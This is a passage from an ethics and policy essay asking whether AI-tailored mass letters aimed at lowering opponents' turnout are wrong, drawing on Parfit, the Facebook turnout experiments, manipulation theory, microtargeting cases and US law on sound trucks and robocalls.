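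Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the reminder with their friends' pictures than among people who got no message. The true effect could have been anywhere from under 0.1 points to about 0.7 (the standard error was 0.17). The reminder without pictures had no measurable effect. Bond and colleagues estimated that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 because a close friend had received it, for a total of 340,000 extra votes, or about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population.

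Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. The estimated effect per person was smaller, at 0.24 points, and was distinguishable from zero only after they controlled for whether people had voted in 2010. But Facebook had grown, so the estimated number of people brought out directly rose to 90,000, and the estimated total, including votes gained through friends, was 270,000. The larger audience more than offset the smaller effect per person, as someone worried about scale would predict. The estimates of votes gained through friends are less certain in both years, because they multiply a tiny effect per friend by a very large number of friendships.

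A defender of the five million letters can ask why it is wrong to subtract 25,000 votes with harmless messages if it is fine to add 340,000 that way. One reply is that almost everyone votes if every party mobilizes as hard as it can, but if every party demobilizes as hard as it can, the people who are hardest to discourage decide the election. A get-out-the-vote drive also leaves the other side's votes in place.

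That reply is good but incomplete, because selective mobilization can leave people out too. Ross and Spencer's *Voter Data, Democratic Inequality, and the Risk of Political Violence* (2024) argues that campaigns have widened the turnout gap between rich and poor Americans by concentrating on people who have voted before. In the 2020 election, 53 percent of citizens with family incomes below $30,000 reported voting, compared with 83 percent of those with incomes above $100,000. Ross and Spencer found that turnout among the poor is lower in states that give campaigns each person's voting history, and that campaigns are far less likely to contact the poor after a state starts to provide it. The comparison between states is weak evidence about cause because states differ in many other ways. The change over time is somewhat better evidence.

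A canvasser who skips a poor household does not wrong it, but many such decisions together may leave poor people as a class with little influence. Ross and Spencer treat this as a failure of the system and don't accuse any canvasser of wrongdoing. They propose limits on data, along with cash grants for parties that raise turnout above their past average and for campaigns that report the most donors. So many acts can together harm democracy even if none of them is wrong, and a critic of the letters needs to show more than a harmful combined effect.

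Adding the campaign's purpose could fill the gap in the argument. The campaign that skips a poor household doesn't mind if the people there vote, but doesn't think reaching them is worth the money. A campaign that discourages Denise targets her to keep her from voting. On this version, the campaign's aim makes the plan objectionable, and the number of votes determines how serious the wrong is. This is more plausible than a version based on the total alone, but it implies that scale can't make an otherwise acceptable plan wrong.

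### Digital gerrymandering

In *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, a 2014 article in The New Republic, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain imagines a partisan version of the Facebook experiment. Facebook can predict users' politics from what they "like". In his scenario, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs the company, prefers one candidate and has the reminder to vote shown only to people who will probably support that candidate, who wins as a result. Zittrain calls this *digital gerrymandering*, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

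The reminders are hard to fault on content alone, since each is true and encourages people to do something most of them think they should do. The users with the best reason to complain are those who received no reminder, and they may never find out that others were reminded.

The plan in this example is wrongful although each message is harmless, as the aggregate-effect argument requires. But the wrong seems to lie in a breach of users' trust in the platform rather than in the effect on turnout. Political parties also remind only their own supporters to vote, and few people object. If a party and a platform sent the same reminder to the same people, with the same effect on turnout, only the platform would be acting underhandedly. Zittrain notes that users expect such companies to pass on other people's content and to find what is relevant to them, not to rearrange it secretly for a political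 purpose.

Digital gerrymandering shows that a plan can be wrong even when none of its messages is. It is wrong because it abuses a position of trust, not because of the number of votes involved. A campaign that signs its letters to Denise isn't abusing such a position, because she knows that it wants to win. The comparison would better fit an AI company whose general-purpose assistant encouraged only one party's supporters to vote.

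Zittrain opposes a law against digital gerrymandering because companies have a constitutional right to decide how to present content, particularly when none of it is false. He would rather persuade them to become "information fiduciaries", an idea he takes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin. Like doctors and lawyers, they would promise not to use what they know about people for their own purposes. The government could offer tax breaks or legal immunities in return.

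Outsiders would find digital gerrymandering hard to detect. Facebook drew strong criticism for a study published in 2014 that filtered emotional posts out of users' feeds without their knowledge. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a study of reminders to vote on social media, reports that no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since then. The lack of admissions is weak evidence that no such manipulation has taken place, because a platform that had done it would have little reason to admit it.

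### The voter's own choice

Parfit's victims have no say in how much pain they feel, but Denise can read a letter, think about it and decide for herself whether to vote. If she stays home, she is acting on a reason the campaign gave her. The total is then 25,000 free decisions that people are entitled to make.

A critic can answer that a campaign can predict what a large group will do without predicting what any one recipient will do. If it knows from past tests that one recipient in 200 will stay home because of its message, it can't treat the lost votes as a surprise. Being able to predict the total makes the campaign partly responsible for it, but doesn't show that the total is bad, since a campaign can also predict that a good speech will win over 25,000 people.

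I think the better answer is to question how much choosing takes place.

The email that lowered turnout in Florida in 2016 only reminded people to vote, so nobody who stayed home because of it was persuaded by an argument for abstaining. If discouraging messages work the same way, by adding to people's stress or weariness with politics, the lost votes aren't the reasoned decisions this objection relies on.

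The objection is still strong when the persuasion is honest. Suppose the letters give Denise true reasons not to vote, and she would still accept those reasons after learning who sent the letters and why. Then the campaign has persuaded her fairly, and persuading many other people in the same way doesn't obviously wrong anyone. The critic has a better case if most of the 25,000 would have voted had they known what the sender wanted.

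### When both sides do it

A campaign might also say that its rival is free to send the same kind of letters. Suppose each side reaches a million of the other's supporters and lowers their turnout by 1.86 percentage points. Each loses 18,600 votes. The margin stays the same, so neither candidate has a complaint, but 37,200 fewer people have voted.

Parfit describes a similar problem. Many fishermen share a lake, and each does better by catching as much as he can, whatever the others do. Each one's extra catch takes only a trivial amount from any other fisherman, so none of them thinks he is doing anything wrong, but within a few seasons they can't feed their children. Rival campaigns may find the problem harder to escape in some ways. The fishermen all suffer when the fish run out, but a campaign can win just as well in a small electorate as in a large one, so it has less reason to agree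 to a truce.

The effects may not cancel out, either. The Florida email seems to have lowered turnout much more among Black voters than among white voters. If one side's supporters are much easier to discourage, that side loses more votes when both are free to discourage each other's supporters.

### Effects nobody knows in advance

When a campaign sends its letters, it does not know how many people will stay home or how close the election will be. It seems odd for a letter's legitimacy to depend on a later count.

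Parfit's 1988 draft offers a way around this problem. Ten miners are in one of two flooding shafts, and the rescuers don't know which. Closing one gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing another gate does the reverse, and closing a third saves nine either way. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know one of the others would turn out better. What people ought to do depends on what they have reason to believe when they act, so Parfit weighs each possible effect of an act by multiplying it by its chance of happening.

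By this standard, the professors who emailed Florida voters did nothing wrong, because they had good reason to expect turnout to rise. If a campaign acts wrongly by sending letters it expects to remove 25,000 votes, it acts just as wrongly when the letters turn out to have no effect. A campaign also can't excuse itself by refusing to measure what its letters do, because Parfit's test is what it *ought* to believe. But even an honest campaign has only vague evidence. Even the Acronym experiment left it unclear whether its advertisements lowered turnout among Trump leaners at all.

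### How many lost votes are enough?

Under this argument, the plan must remove "enough" votes to matter, but no particular number seems right. If the threshold were enough votes to change the result, the same plan would be acceptable in a safe state and wrong in a close one.

We can do without a threshold. Parfit cites an estimate that one vote in a large, closely contested state has about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. He argues that voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects hundreds of millions of people. The same reasoning applies when a campaign removes votes. If the chances simply add up, removing 25,000 votes in such a state has about a one in 4,000 chance of changing who becomes president. That chance is small, but far too large to ignore when so much depends on the result, and the plan becomes more serious with each further vote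 it is likely to remove.

A critic who argues this way can no longer say that each message is harmless, because the volunteer's single conversation also carries a tiny expected loss of votes. She could say instead that the volunteer's interest in speaking his mind easily outweighs that loss. When someone sends five million letters, the expected loss grows five-million-fold, while the sender's interest in speaking does not. But five million people also have an interest in hearing what the letters say, so it isn't clear that the balance changes.

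The alternative is to accept that the boundary is vague. No single turn of a torturer's switch changes mild pain into severe pain, but the torturer can't use that as a defense. Vagueness is a bigger problem for officials, who have to tell people in advance what they may do. Courts have struggled with it in privacy cases, where many lawful observations may add up to an unlawful search.

### What limited campaigns before AI

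Well-funded campaigns reached millions of people long before AI could write for them. If the aggregate-effect argument is sound, some of those campaigns were wrong too. Its premises don't involve AI, and a plan to remove 25,000 votes is no better if people write the letters by hand. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026) reports Kim saying that AI makes her findings about 2016 more relevant because campaigns can now pick out the right people more precisely. But that is microtargeting, which doesn't depend on how many messages campaigns write.

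AI could still matter by removing constraints on such plans, most obviously money. Ross and Spencer note that limited budgets force campaigns to choose whom to contact. They are writing about encouraging voters, but it is reasonable to infer that a campaign short of money for its own supporters would hesitate to spend much on discouraging the other side's. Writing five million separate letters would take 400 people a year. AI removes most of that cost, but not the cost of delivering the letters.

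The other limit is the need for workers, because a plan that relies on many people can fail if some refuse, and any of them can reveal it. An official of the 2016 Trump campaign described its "voter suppression operations" to journalists. A former SCL executive explained who was behind "Do So!", and a member of the War Room testified against Douglass Mackey. Replacing 400 letter-writers with an AI system might reduce the number of potential witnesses from 400 to a handful. This is an inference from how these cases came to light, and nobody seems to have tested whether fear of exposure deters campaigns.

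Campaigns have never needed many willing staff to send everyone the same message. By his own account, SCL's head of elections drew up the artwork for "Do So!" in his hotel room. But sending millions of people a different message each required a large staff, and the need to find enough willing people restrained campaigns. AI therefore removes the most restraint when it combines scale with personalization. AI companies might add a new restraint by training their systems to refuse such work, but a campaign could look for a system that doesn't refuse.

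Free speech is easier to defend when the other side can answer, and mass-produced private messages may be hard to answer because the other side doesn't see them. Denise's party can use AI to write five million replies as cheaply as the original letters, but it first has to find out what to reply to. In 2016, the Clinton campaign was able to warn people about the false "vote by text" images because it had seen them circulating in public. If each voter gets a different private letter, Denise's party may not know that the letters exist, let alone which mentioned hospital funding and which mentioned the candidate's old remark. A public archive of campaign messages would help, but no journalist could read five million letters, and a rival would probably need its own AI system to search them.

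## Does tailoring a message to each voter change what is being done?

Suppose the rival campaign has decided to write to five million of its opponent's supporters. It can send everyone the same letter attacking their candidate's record, or have an AI system write each person a different one. The number of recipients and the postage are the same either way, so any moral difference must come from the tailoring or from what the campaign does to make it possible.

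Denise's letter would be easy to tailor. Suppose she complained online last winter that her candidate had promised safer hospital staffing and then dropped the subject, and that she was tired of politicians. The campaign buys a file that includes her posts. The generic letter has one line on health care, but hers is entirely about the dropped promise, and everything in it is true. It is probably only slightly more likely than the generic letter to keep her home, since personalization has added little to persuasion in most experiments so far. It could still be a worse way to treat her.

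### Is the tailored letter manipulative?

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Persuasion, in the paper's sense, openly offers a person reasons or incentives, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option. In both cases she knows what is happening. A manipulator interferes with her decision without her noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness in how she thinks or feels.

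Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who wave a martini in front of him are tempting him, but he can see what they are doing and take it into account. Other friends know that he worries about his weight, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. Susser and colleagues say that the second group manipulates him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink. On this view, a message can be manipulative even if it is truthful and good for its recipient.

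Nobody is aware of everything that influences them, so the definition needs some limit on what counts as hidden. Susser and colleagues ask whether an influence violates assumptions that people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a cigarette packet correctly assume that health officials want to discourage them from smoking. If smokers learned that the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to require the warnings, they would rightly feel manipulated.

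Denise would probably assume many other people got the same letter. She might conclude that the dropped promise has become a major issue in the election, although the campaign mentioned it only because she had. She might also think the sender wants her vote, when it wants her to stay home. If the campaign is relying on these mistakes, the letter is manipulative by this definition. Susser and colleagues also call Cambridge Analytica's political advertisements manipulative, because few recipients would have known that the firm had tailored them or how.

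But the letter is manipulative because it conceals its purpose, not because it is tailored. In this account, hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation. Targeting is "an exacerbating condition", because a message aimed at a person's particular weakness is likely to work better. A generic letter that concealed its purpose would also be manipulative, but a tailored letter would not be if it told Denise why she was getting it and what the sender hoped she would do.

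The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks manipulation can be open. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. One of his examples is a campaign advertisement that shows ugly photographs of an opponent over frightening music, with accurate quotations taken out of context. Viewers can see what the sponsor wants. In an interview for the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as a form of trickery, but his example is an open guilt trip in which he announces how sad he'll be if people dislike his book. The definition given by Susser et al. would not cover that.

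Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. If the police have good reason to trick a kidnapper, they have presumably engaged his powers of reflection as much as they ought to, so it seems they haven't manipulated him. Sunstein had already answered in a footnote that the word refers to how much reflection is involved and not to whether the influence is justified, though this leaves open how much reflection is enough.

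By Sunstein's test, a lot depends on how the letter uses Denise's disillusionment. Her candidate's dropped promise is relevant to whether he deserves her support, and a letter that lays out the facts gives her something to think about. If the AI system waited until she had worked three long shifts in a row and then wrote whatever would deepen her weariness with politics, it would bypass her judgement. Susser and colleagues discuss a similar case from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about reaching teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. Facebook denied that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state.

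Fitting a message to someone's personality is closer to the second kind of letter than the first. Scientific American's *Political Ads Tailored to Voters’ Personalities Could Transform the Electoral Landscape*, an article by researchers at the University of Bristol, describes using ChatGPT to rewrite political advertisements for people who were more or less open to new experiences. A vaccine advertisement promised open-minded people something extraordinary, while the version for less open people stressed protecting the family. The tailoring changed the tone without giving readers a better reason to support the cause. The researchers call the large-scale use of this technique "furtive manipulation", although *Study Suggests We Should Worry About Political Microtargeting Powered by Generative AI* (Bernard, 2024) reports that the effects they measured were fairly small. The researchers propose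 software that would alert people when a message has been microtargeted, which would make the tailoring visible but wouldn't stop it.

### Canvassers do it too

Campaigners have always adapted their message to the person in front of them. A volunteer who learns on the doorstep that a voter is a nurse will talk about hospitals, and nobody thinks this wrongs the voter. Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, makes a similar point about shopping. A shop assistant remembers that a customer always buys shoes with laces, so he offers her laces when she picks a pair that comes without them. He has predicted her preferences without her consent, and it would be silly to object.

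Holmen concludes that personalized advertising threatens people's autonomy no more than generic advertising does. He responds to the complaint that it narrows what they see by saying that the other products are still on sale, and that someone may learn from a personalized advertisement about an option she didn't know she had. Denise might likewise learn something from her letter about her candidate's record on hospitals that a general letter would have had no room for.

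This is a good defence of relevance, but it doesn't address how the campaign learned about Denise. The shoe shop customer knows how the assistant learned her taste, because she bought shoes from him, whereas Denise told the campaign nothing. If a volunteer turned up at her door with a printout of her old posts, she would be unsettled by where he got the information, even though he was human and every word he said was relevant.

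The other difference is that the assistant benefits from finding out what the customer wants, while the rival campaign benefits if Denise fails to support the candidate she prefers. The more the campaign knows about her, the better it can work against her. Holmen was writing about consumers and doesn't consider this. This conflict of interest is a good reason to be more suspicious of tailoring in a demobilization campaign than in a shop, but it also exists when the campaign sends a generic letter.

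Jongepier and Wieland argue in *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means* that online manipulators act wrongly because they treat people purely as instruments, whether or not harm results. That would explain how the campaign could wrong Denise even if she votes anyway. Benn and Lazar (2021) think, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, that objections to this sort of influence are more convincing when they concern the whole system than one interaction. Their view suggests that Denise should worry less about her own letter than about a campaign holding files on millions of people that it can use in this way.

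### No common audience

A campaign can mislead people by choosing which true things to tell whom. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a politician named Peter who uses only honest, well-supported arguments but shows each voter only the ones likely to win her over. Mitchell draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect a speaker to tell them as much as the conversation requires. Someone who gives a driver directions to the station but doesn't mention that the road is one-way has misled him without saying anything false. Peter's voters assume they have seen more or less his whole case, so they get the wrong idea of what he stands for. Lack of space doesn't excuse him, because he shows each voter the same few arguments repeatedly.

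The argument is weaker for attacks. Denise doesn't expect the rival campaign to give a complete account of her candidate, though she might expect it to lead with what it considers his worst fault. The argument also depends on voters not knowing about the selection. Once people expect every campaign letter to be tailored, they will stop assuming that theirs contains the sender's whole case.

Voters who each receive a different letter won't know what the other letters say, and neither will the candidate under attack. *Dark Advertising and the Democratic Process* (Saunders 2020) discusses online advertisements that only their targets see. Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, wrote that the campaign had put about 98 percent of its marketing budget into digital advertising and that not one journalist had reported how it spent the money. Saunders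 worries that nobody can challenge or fact-check such advertisements, because they never become part of a public discussion.

Saunders doesn't think democracy strictly requires public discussion. He imagines a country where honest, equally well-funded parties campaign only through private online correspondence with each citizen. The citizens are well informed and vote according to their values, so the country still seems to be a democracy. Public discussion matters more in actual countries, because it helps protect them against parties that are dishonest or much richer than their rivals. He also points out that tailoring messages is an old practice. When candidates toured by train and newspapers were local, a candidate could say different things in different towns and trust that no one would compare them.

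In 2024, Future Coalition PAC, a super PAC with ties to Republicans, did something similar with Kamala Harris's record on Israel. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. According to 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting Muslims*, advertisements in Michigan ZIP codes with many Muslim voters presented Harris as a close friend of Israel. In Pennsylvania ZIP codes with many Jewish voters, they called her antisemitic and said she supported denying Israel weapons. HuffPost's *Elon Musk Helped Fund The Most Cynical Super PAC* describes the aim as discouraging both groups at once.

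The Michigan advertisements were complimentary if taken literally. CNN (2024) describes one that praised Harris as a strong leader and showed her Jewish husband, Doug Emhoff, wearing a yarmulke and visiting Auschwitz. Critics accused the group of using antisemitic tropes, according to Jewish Insider's *Future Coalition PAC continues to air inflammatory ads targeting Harris’ Israel record* (2024). Nearly 146,000 Muslim Americans voted in Michigan in 2020, when Joe Biden won the state by about 150,000 votes, so the audience was worth reaching. None of this reporting shows whether the advertisements changed anyone's mind or kept anyone from voting.

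Sending the attacks to separate audiences made them harder for Harris to answer. If she had reassured Michigan voters that she was willing to be tough on Israel, she would have seemed to confirm the ads in Pennsylvania, and reassuring Pennsylvania voters that she supported Israel would have seemed to confirm the ads in Michigan. The ad campaign put her in this position through microtargeting, choosing recipients by ZIP code and writing for groups, without needing to personalize messages for each voter.

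### Would an archive help?

Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris' Israel record* (2024) reported Future Coalition PAC's contradictory ads in September, well before the election, and 404 Media later worked out the targeted ZIP codes from data that Snapchat publishes about the ads it carries. An archive that shows an ad's text, sponsor and intended audience can therefore expose a campaign that tells two groups opposite things.

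An archive of advertisements would be less useful against five million different letters. Two contradictory advertisements make a news story because a reader can compare them at a glance. If one letter focuses on hospitals and the next on taxes, they may differ only in emphasis, which leaves no contradiction to report. The archive would also miss letters, emails and chatbot conversations unless lawmakers extended it to cover them.

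Publishing personalized letters would also create a privacy problem. Denise's letter is built around her job and her disappointment with her candidate, so her colleagues might recognize her even with the name removed. Blanking out those details in the archive would hide the tailoring journalists wanted to examine. A better record might be the instructions the campaign gave the AI system and a list of the kinds of data the campaign supplied. Those might fill a few pages, and they would show whether the campaign had asked for reasons to support its candidate or for whatever would keep each reader at home.

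### Choosing voters by race or religion

Future Coalition PAC chose its audiences by where Muslims and Jews live. A related group, also funded by Musk, aimed Snapchat advertisements at likely Black voters, claiming that Harris wanted to ban menthol cigarettes. 404 Media notes that 81 percent of Black smokers choose menthols. Someone could object to choosing audiences by religion or race even if every advertisement were accurate.

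Suppose Denise is Black, and the campaign sends the generic letter only to Black supporters of her candidate. A white colleague who shares her politics, and whose vote counts just as much, gets no letter. The text is no worse than before, but the campaign now treats Denise's race as a reason to want her not to vote, in a country where people have used terror to keep Black citizens from voting. If the letters work, Black voters as a group also lose influence over what the government does.

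Choosing an audience by race or religion isn't always wrong. Jewish Insider reports that Harris and Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, also ran microtargeted ads for Arab and Muslim voters in Michigan. Groups that register young Latinos have to select people by age and ethnicity. These campaigns target people to win their votes or get them to participate, so the targeting doesn't reduce the group's political influence.

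Many cases are less clear because a campaign can compile a list of mostly Black voters without using race, as the Trump campaign may have done in 2016 by looking for firm Clinton supporters. One test is whether the campaign would have left Denise off its list if she were white with the same politics. If so, it discriminated against her. If not, the effect on Black voters may still be a reason to stop, but a weaker one. A strict rule against such effects would forbid campaigns from criticizing a candidate to his most loyal supporters whenever most of them belonged to one race.

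None of this depends on tailoring, since every Black voter who got the letter could have received the same text. But an AI system could also bring discrimination into the text. Susser and colleagues cite research showing that Facebook "likes" alone can predict a person's race and religion. A system told only to write whatever works best on each person might write more discouraging letters to Black readers than to white ones, even if nobody at the campaign asked it to. The campaign could check for this by comparing the letters before sending them, so it couldn't easily claim that it didn't know.

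### Reasons that nobody holds

The volunteer at Denise's door believes what he tells her. The AI system wrote her letter by working out what would affect her, and perhaps nobody at the campaign has read it or cares about hospital staffing. Is the letter still advocacy? Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) suggest in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that people expect political persuasion to be authentic and accountable. A voter can take a human campaigner's visit as a sign of conviction, even if it is also strategic, and can hold the campaigner responsible for what he says.

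Insincere advocacy is common, though, and often respectable. Lawyers argue for clients they doubt, and speechwriters give politicians reasons they hadn't thought of. Denise also doesn't need to know what the sender thinks to check whether her candidate dropped his promise. If the claim is true and relevant, it is a reason for her even if no one at the campaign cares about it.

But when a politician delivers a speech, he adopts its arguments as his own, and his critics can quote them back to him. Nobody has adopted the arguments in Denise's letter. Her letter might complain that her candidate spends too little on hospitals, while her neighbour's complains that he wastes public money, and a campaign that sends both isn't putting forward a view of the candidate. A volunteer who said both things on the same street would at least know that he was contradicting himself.

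A campaign could avoid this by listing criticisms it is prepared to defend in public and letting the AI system choose among them. It would then be like Mitchell's Peter, who believes all his arguments but doesn't show everyone all of them. The list wouldn't excuse expressions of sympathy, though. If the letter says that its writer shares Denise's disappointment, and no such writer exists, the campaign has told her something false about the letter's source.

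### What the public objects to

Most Americans dislike AI-assisted outreach, but they dislike deception more. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) report an April 2024 survey of 1,199 Americans. Each person judged nine of 15 ways a campaign might use AI. The table shows how often they said a use worried them or broke campaign norms.

| Use of AI | Worrying | Breaks norms |
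|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
| Automating interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Optimizing advertisements | 64% | 58% |
| Data-driven targeting | 56% | 56% |
| Allocating resources | 50% | 48% |

The researchers classed automated interactions as an ordinary part of running a campaign, but these drew about as much disapproval as deceptive robocalls. People may mind dealing with a machine more than they mind a campaign using their data. A 2026 poll in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* suggests otherwise. In that poll, 43 percent of voters accepted campaigns using AI to analyze voter data, but only 26 percent accepted campaigns targeting voters with personalized messages.

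People also want to know about AI use that isn't deceptive. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, a survey of 1,000 people in May 2026, 74 percent said campaigns should always have to disclose using AI to write or edit messages. Only 8 percent would limit the requirement to misleading content. But many people probably think of falsehoods when pollsters ask about AI and elections. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 survey in which 85 percent expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

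Unpopularity is a poor guide to legitimacy. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a planned conversation about an issue that mattered to them. They varied whether the campaign would use a person or a chatbot, and whether it meant to inform or persuade. People found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organization behind it less. People reacted the same way to open attempts at persuasion, even though persuading voters is the purpose of an election campaign.

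Public disapproval doesn't seem to restrain campaigns much. When Jungherr and colleagues told partisans and independents that a party had used AI deceptively, no group rated the party measurably less favorably. Voters who don't punish a party for deceiving people with AI are unlikely to punish it for tailoring letters.

### An openly tailored letter

Suppose the campaign tries to meet all these objections. Denise's letter says that an AI system wrote it for her using a survey she filled in for the campaign, and that the sender will benefit if she stays home. The campaign ignored race and religion when it chose recipients. It has published its instructions to the AI system, along with every criticism the system was allowed to use, and will defend all of them in public.

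This letter isn't manipulative by Susser and co-authors' definition, or by Sunstein's, provided it gives Denise something to think about. It also doesn't exploit stolen confidences or discriminate against her. Those objections were about secrecy, the use of data and the choice of recipients, and all three could apply to a campaign that sent everyone the same letter. The sincerity objection does apply to personalization when an AI system invents reasons to suit each reader, but not when it picks from criticisms that the campaign really holds.

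Personalization still has one drawback that disclosure doesn't remove. Five million people have each read a different letter, so Denise and her neighbour can't argue about it as they could about an advertisement they had both seen. Doorstep conversations have always had this drawback, and it hardly matters while most campaigning is public. It would matter more if voters heard from candidates mainly through private, tailored messages. Even then, it would harm public debate more than it wronged Denise, and the harm would be just as great if all the letters urged people to vote.

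## When has the law let quantity or method decide?

American law often restricts doing by machine or at scale what a person may lawfully do once, so a campaign can't assume its five million machine-written letters are lawful just because a volunteer may write one. A speaker can talk politics on a street corner, but a city can stop him from using a blaring loudspeaker. A volunteer can dial a stranger's cell phone by hand but generally can't have a machine call and play a recording. The police can follow a suspect's car for an afternoon, but they usually need a warrant to collect a week of location data from his phone.

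So an act's legal status can change when someone does more of it or does it with a better tool. Whether this helps a critic of the letters depends on why the courts thought the difference mattered.

### Sound trucks

Trenton, New Jersey, banned vehicles with loudspeakers that made "loud and raucous noises" from its streets. A patrolman followed the sound of music to a truck near the municipal building, from which a man named Kovacs was apparently commenting on a labor dispute. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949) by five votes to four, although the five justices could not agree on one opinion.

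Justice Stanley Reed, writing for three justices, relied on how intrusive sound trucks are. A passer-by can refuse a pamphlet, and a householder can put up a sign telling canvassers not to ring, but people within earshot of a sound truck can't easily escape it. Reed thought that reaching more people at less cost wasn't enough reason to protect sound trucks when speakers had other easy ways to get publicity.

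Reed held that the truck's low cost and wide reach gave Kovacs no special right to use it, but he did not hold that they made the speech worse. The noise would have been just as objectionable from a truck that was expensive to run and passed only one house. Denise can throw a letter away unread, so she is more like the passer-by offered a pamphlet. Reed's reasoning would fit better if the campaign phoned her 20 times a day, but the problem would then be the number of calls she got rather than the number of people the campaign contacted.

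Reed made one argument about combined effects. He wrote that unrestrained use of loudspeakers throughout a city would be intolerable, and Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the main dissent, agreed "without reservation". One truck might be a minor nuisance, but a city can make rules with all the possible trucks in mind. This somewhat supports judging the letters together. However, the noise from many trucks adds up for the same residents and plainly harms them, while it's still disputed whether honest letters that lower turnout wrong anyone.

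Justice Robert Jackson, who voted with Reed but wrote separately, added that Kovacs had no right to use amplifiers to "drown out the natural speech of others". A campaign that filled people's inboxes until they stopped reading political mail might do something similar. But that objection would apply equally to a flood of letters urging people to vote.

Black's dissent contains a good argument against restricting cheap methods. He pointed out that a few people controlled the newspapers, radio stations and film studios and favored certain candidates. Banning loudspeakers would therefore help speakers who could afford the other channels or win their owners' support. A ban on machine-written letters could have a similar effect, because only a rich campaign could hire 400 people to write the letters instead. Black would have let cities limit loudspeakers' volume and hours, but he read Trenton's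 ordinance as a total ban and noted that nobody had proved Kovacs's truck was loud.

### Robocalls

Robocall law is the closest precedent for treating an automated message differently from an identical human one. When Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991, more than 300,000 solicitors were calling over 18 million Americans every day. The Act generally bars using an automatic dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice to call cell phones without the recipient's consent. A volunteer who dials Denise's number himself and reads her the same script doesn't violate this rule.

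In 2015, Congress exempted calls to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government from its robocall ban. The American Association of Political Consultants and three other groups, which wanted to make political robocalls, sued to strike down the whole ban. They argued that the exemption showed Congress no longer cared much about people's privacy.

In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), six Supreme Court justices agreed that Congress had violated the First Amendment by favoring debt collection over political speech, because it allowed recorded calls requesting payment of a government debt but banned recorded calls requesting campaign donations. But seven justices favored striking out the debt-collection exception and leaving the 1991 ban in place. Debt collectors therefore lost their exception, and the political consultants who had sued still couldn't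 make their calls. As Shanor noted in *Fractured court rules in favor of political consultants in First Amendment challenge*, the consultants won the constitutional argument without getting the practical result they wanted.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the First Amendment permits a robocall ban that applies to everyone. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for three, would have applied a middle standard to rules about a means of communication, weighing the harm to speech against the government's purpose and asking whether less restrictive options were available. Justice Neil Gorsuch would have stopped the government from enforcing the ban against the consultants. He noted that most people no longer pay for each call they receive and now have better tools for blocking unwanted ones.

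Like Trenton's ordinance, the ban is meant to prevent intrusion. Congress found that people considered robocalls an invasion of privacy whatever the caller said. Automation makes calls so cheap that small interruptions can become constant. A letter doesn't interrupt Denise's dinner, so this reason doesn't extend to machine-written letters. It might extend to text messages, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the Act, has long applied the ban to automated texts. However, the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of an automatic dialing system in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), so software that texts people from a stored list of voters will often fall outside it.

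The number of robocalls affects the penalty more than it affects whether the caller has broken the law. People can sue for up to $1,500 per violation, so a caller who makes 10,000 unlawful calls risks far more than one who makes ten, though the first call is already unlawful. Robocall law adds up many small violations, but a critic of the letters has to explain how acts that are each permissible can add up to a violation.

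### The cloned Biden voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that used an AI clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The message discouraged them from voting in the primary by falsely suggesting that doing so would mean giving up their vote in November. The caller ID showed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

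Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged the calls and paid a magician $150 to make the recording. He had also worked for Dean Phillips, who was running against Biden, but Phillips's campaign said it knew nothing about the calls. Kramer said he had acted alone and wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

Kramer's message misled people about how voting works, so it wasn't lawful demobilization as defined here. It would have been just as misleading in his own voice. But regulators and prosecutors objected to different features of the calls, so the case shows how rules about method and rules about content can work in practice.

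On 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the 1991 Act, so a caller who uses one generally needs the recipient's consent, whatever the call's content. The requirement applies to an accurate voting reminder in a cloned voice just as it does to Kramer's message. A volunteer could still read an AI-written script aloud, because the ruling covers the voice, not who wrote the words.

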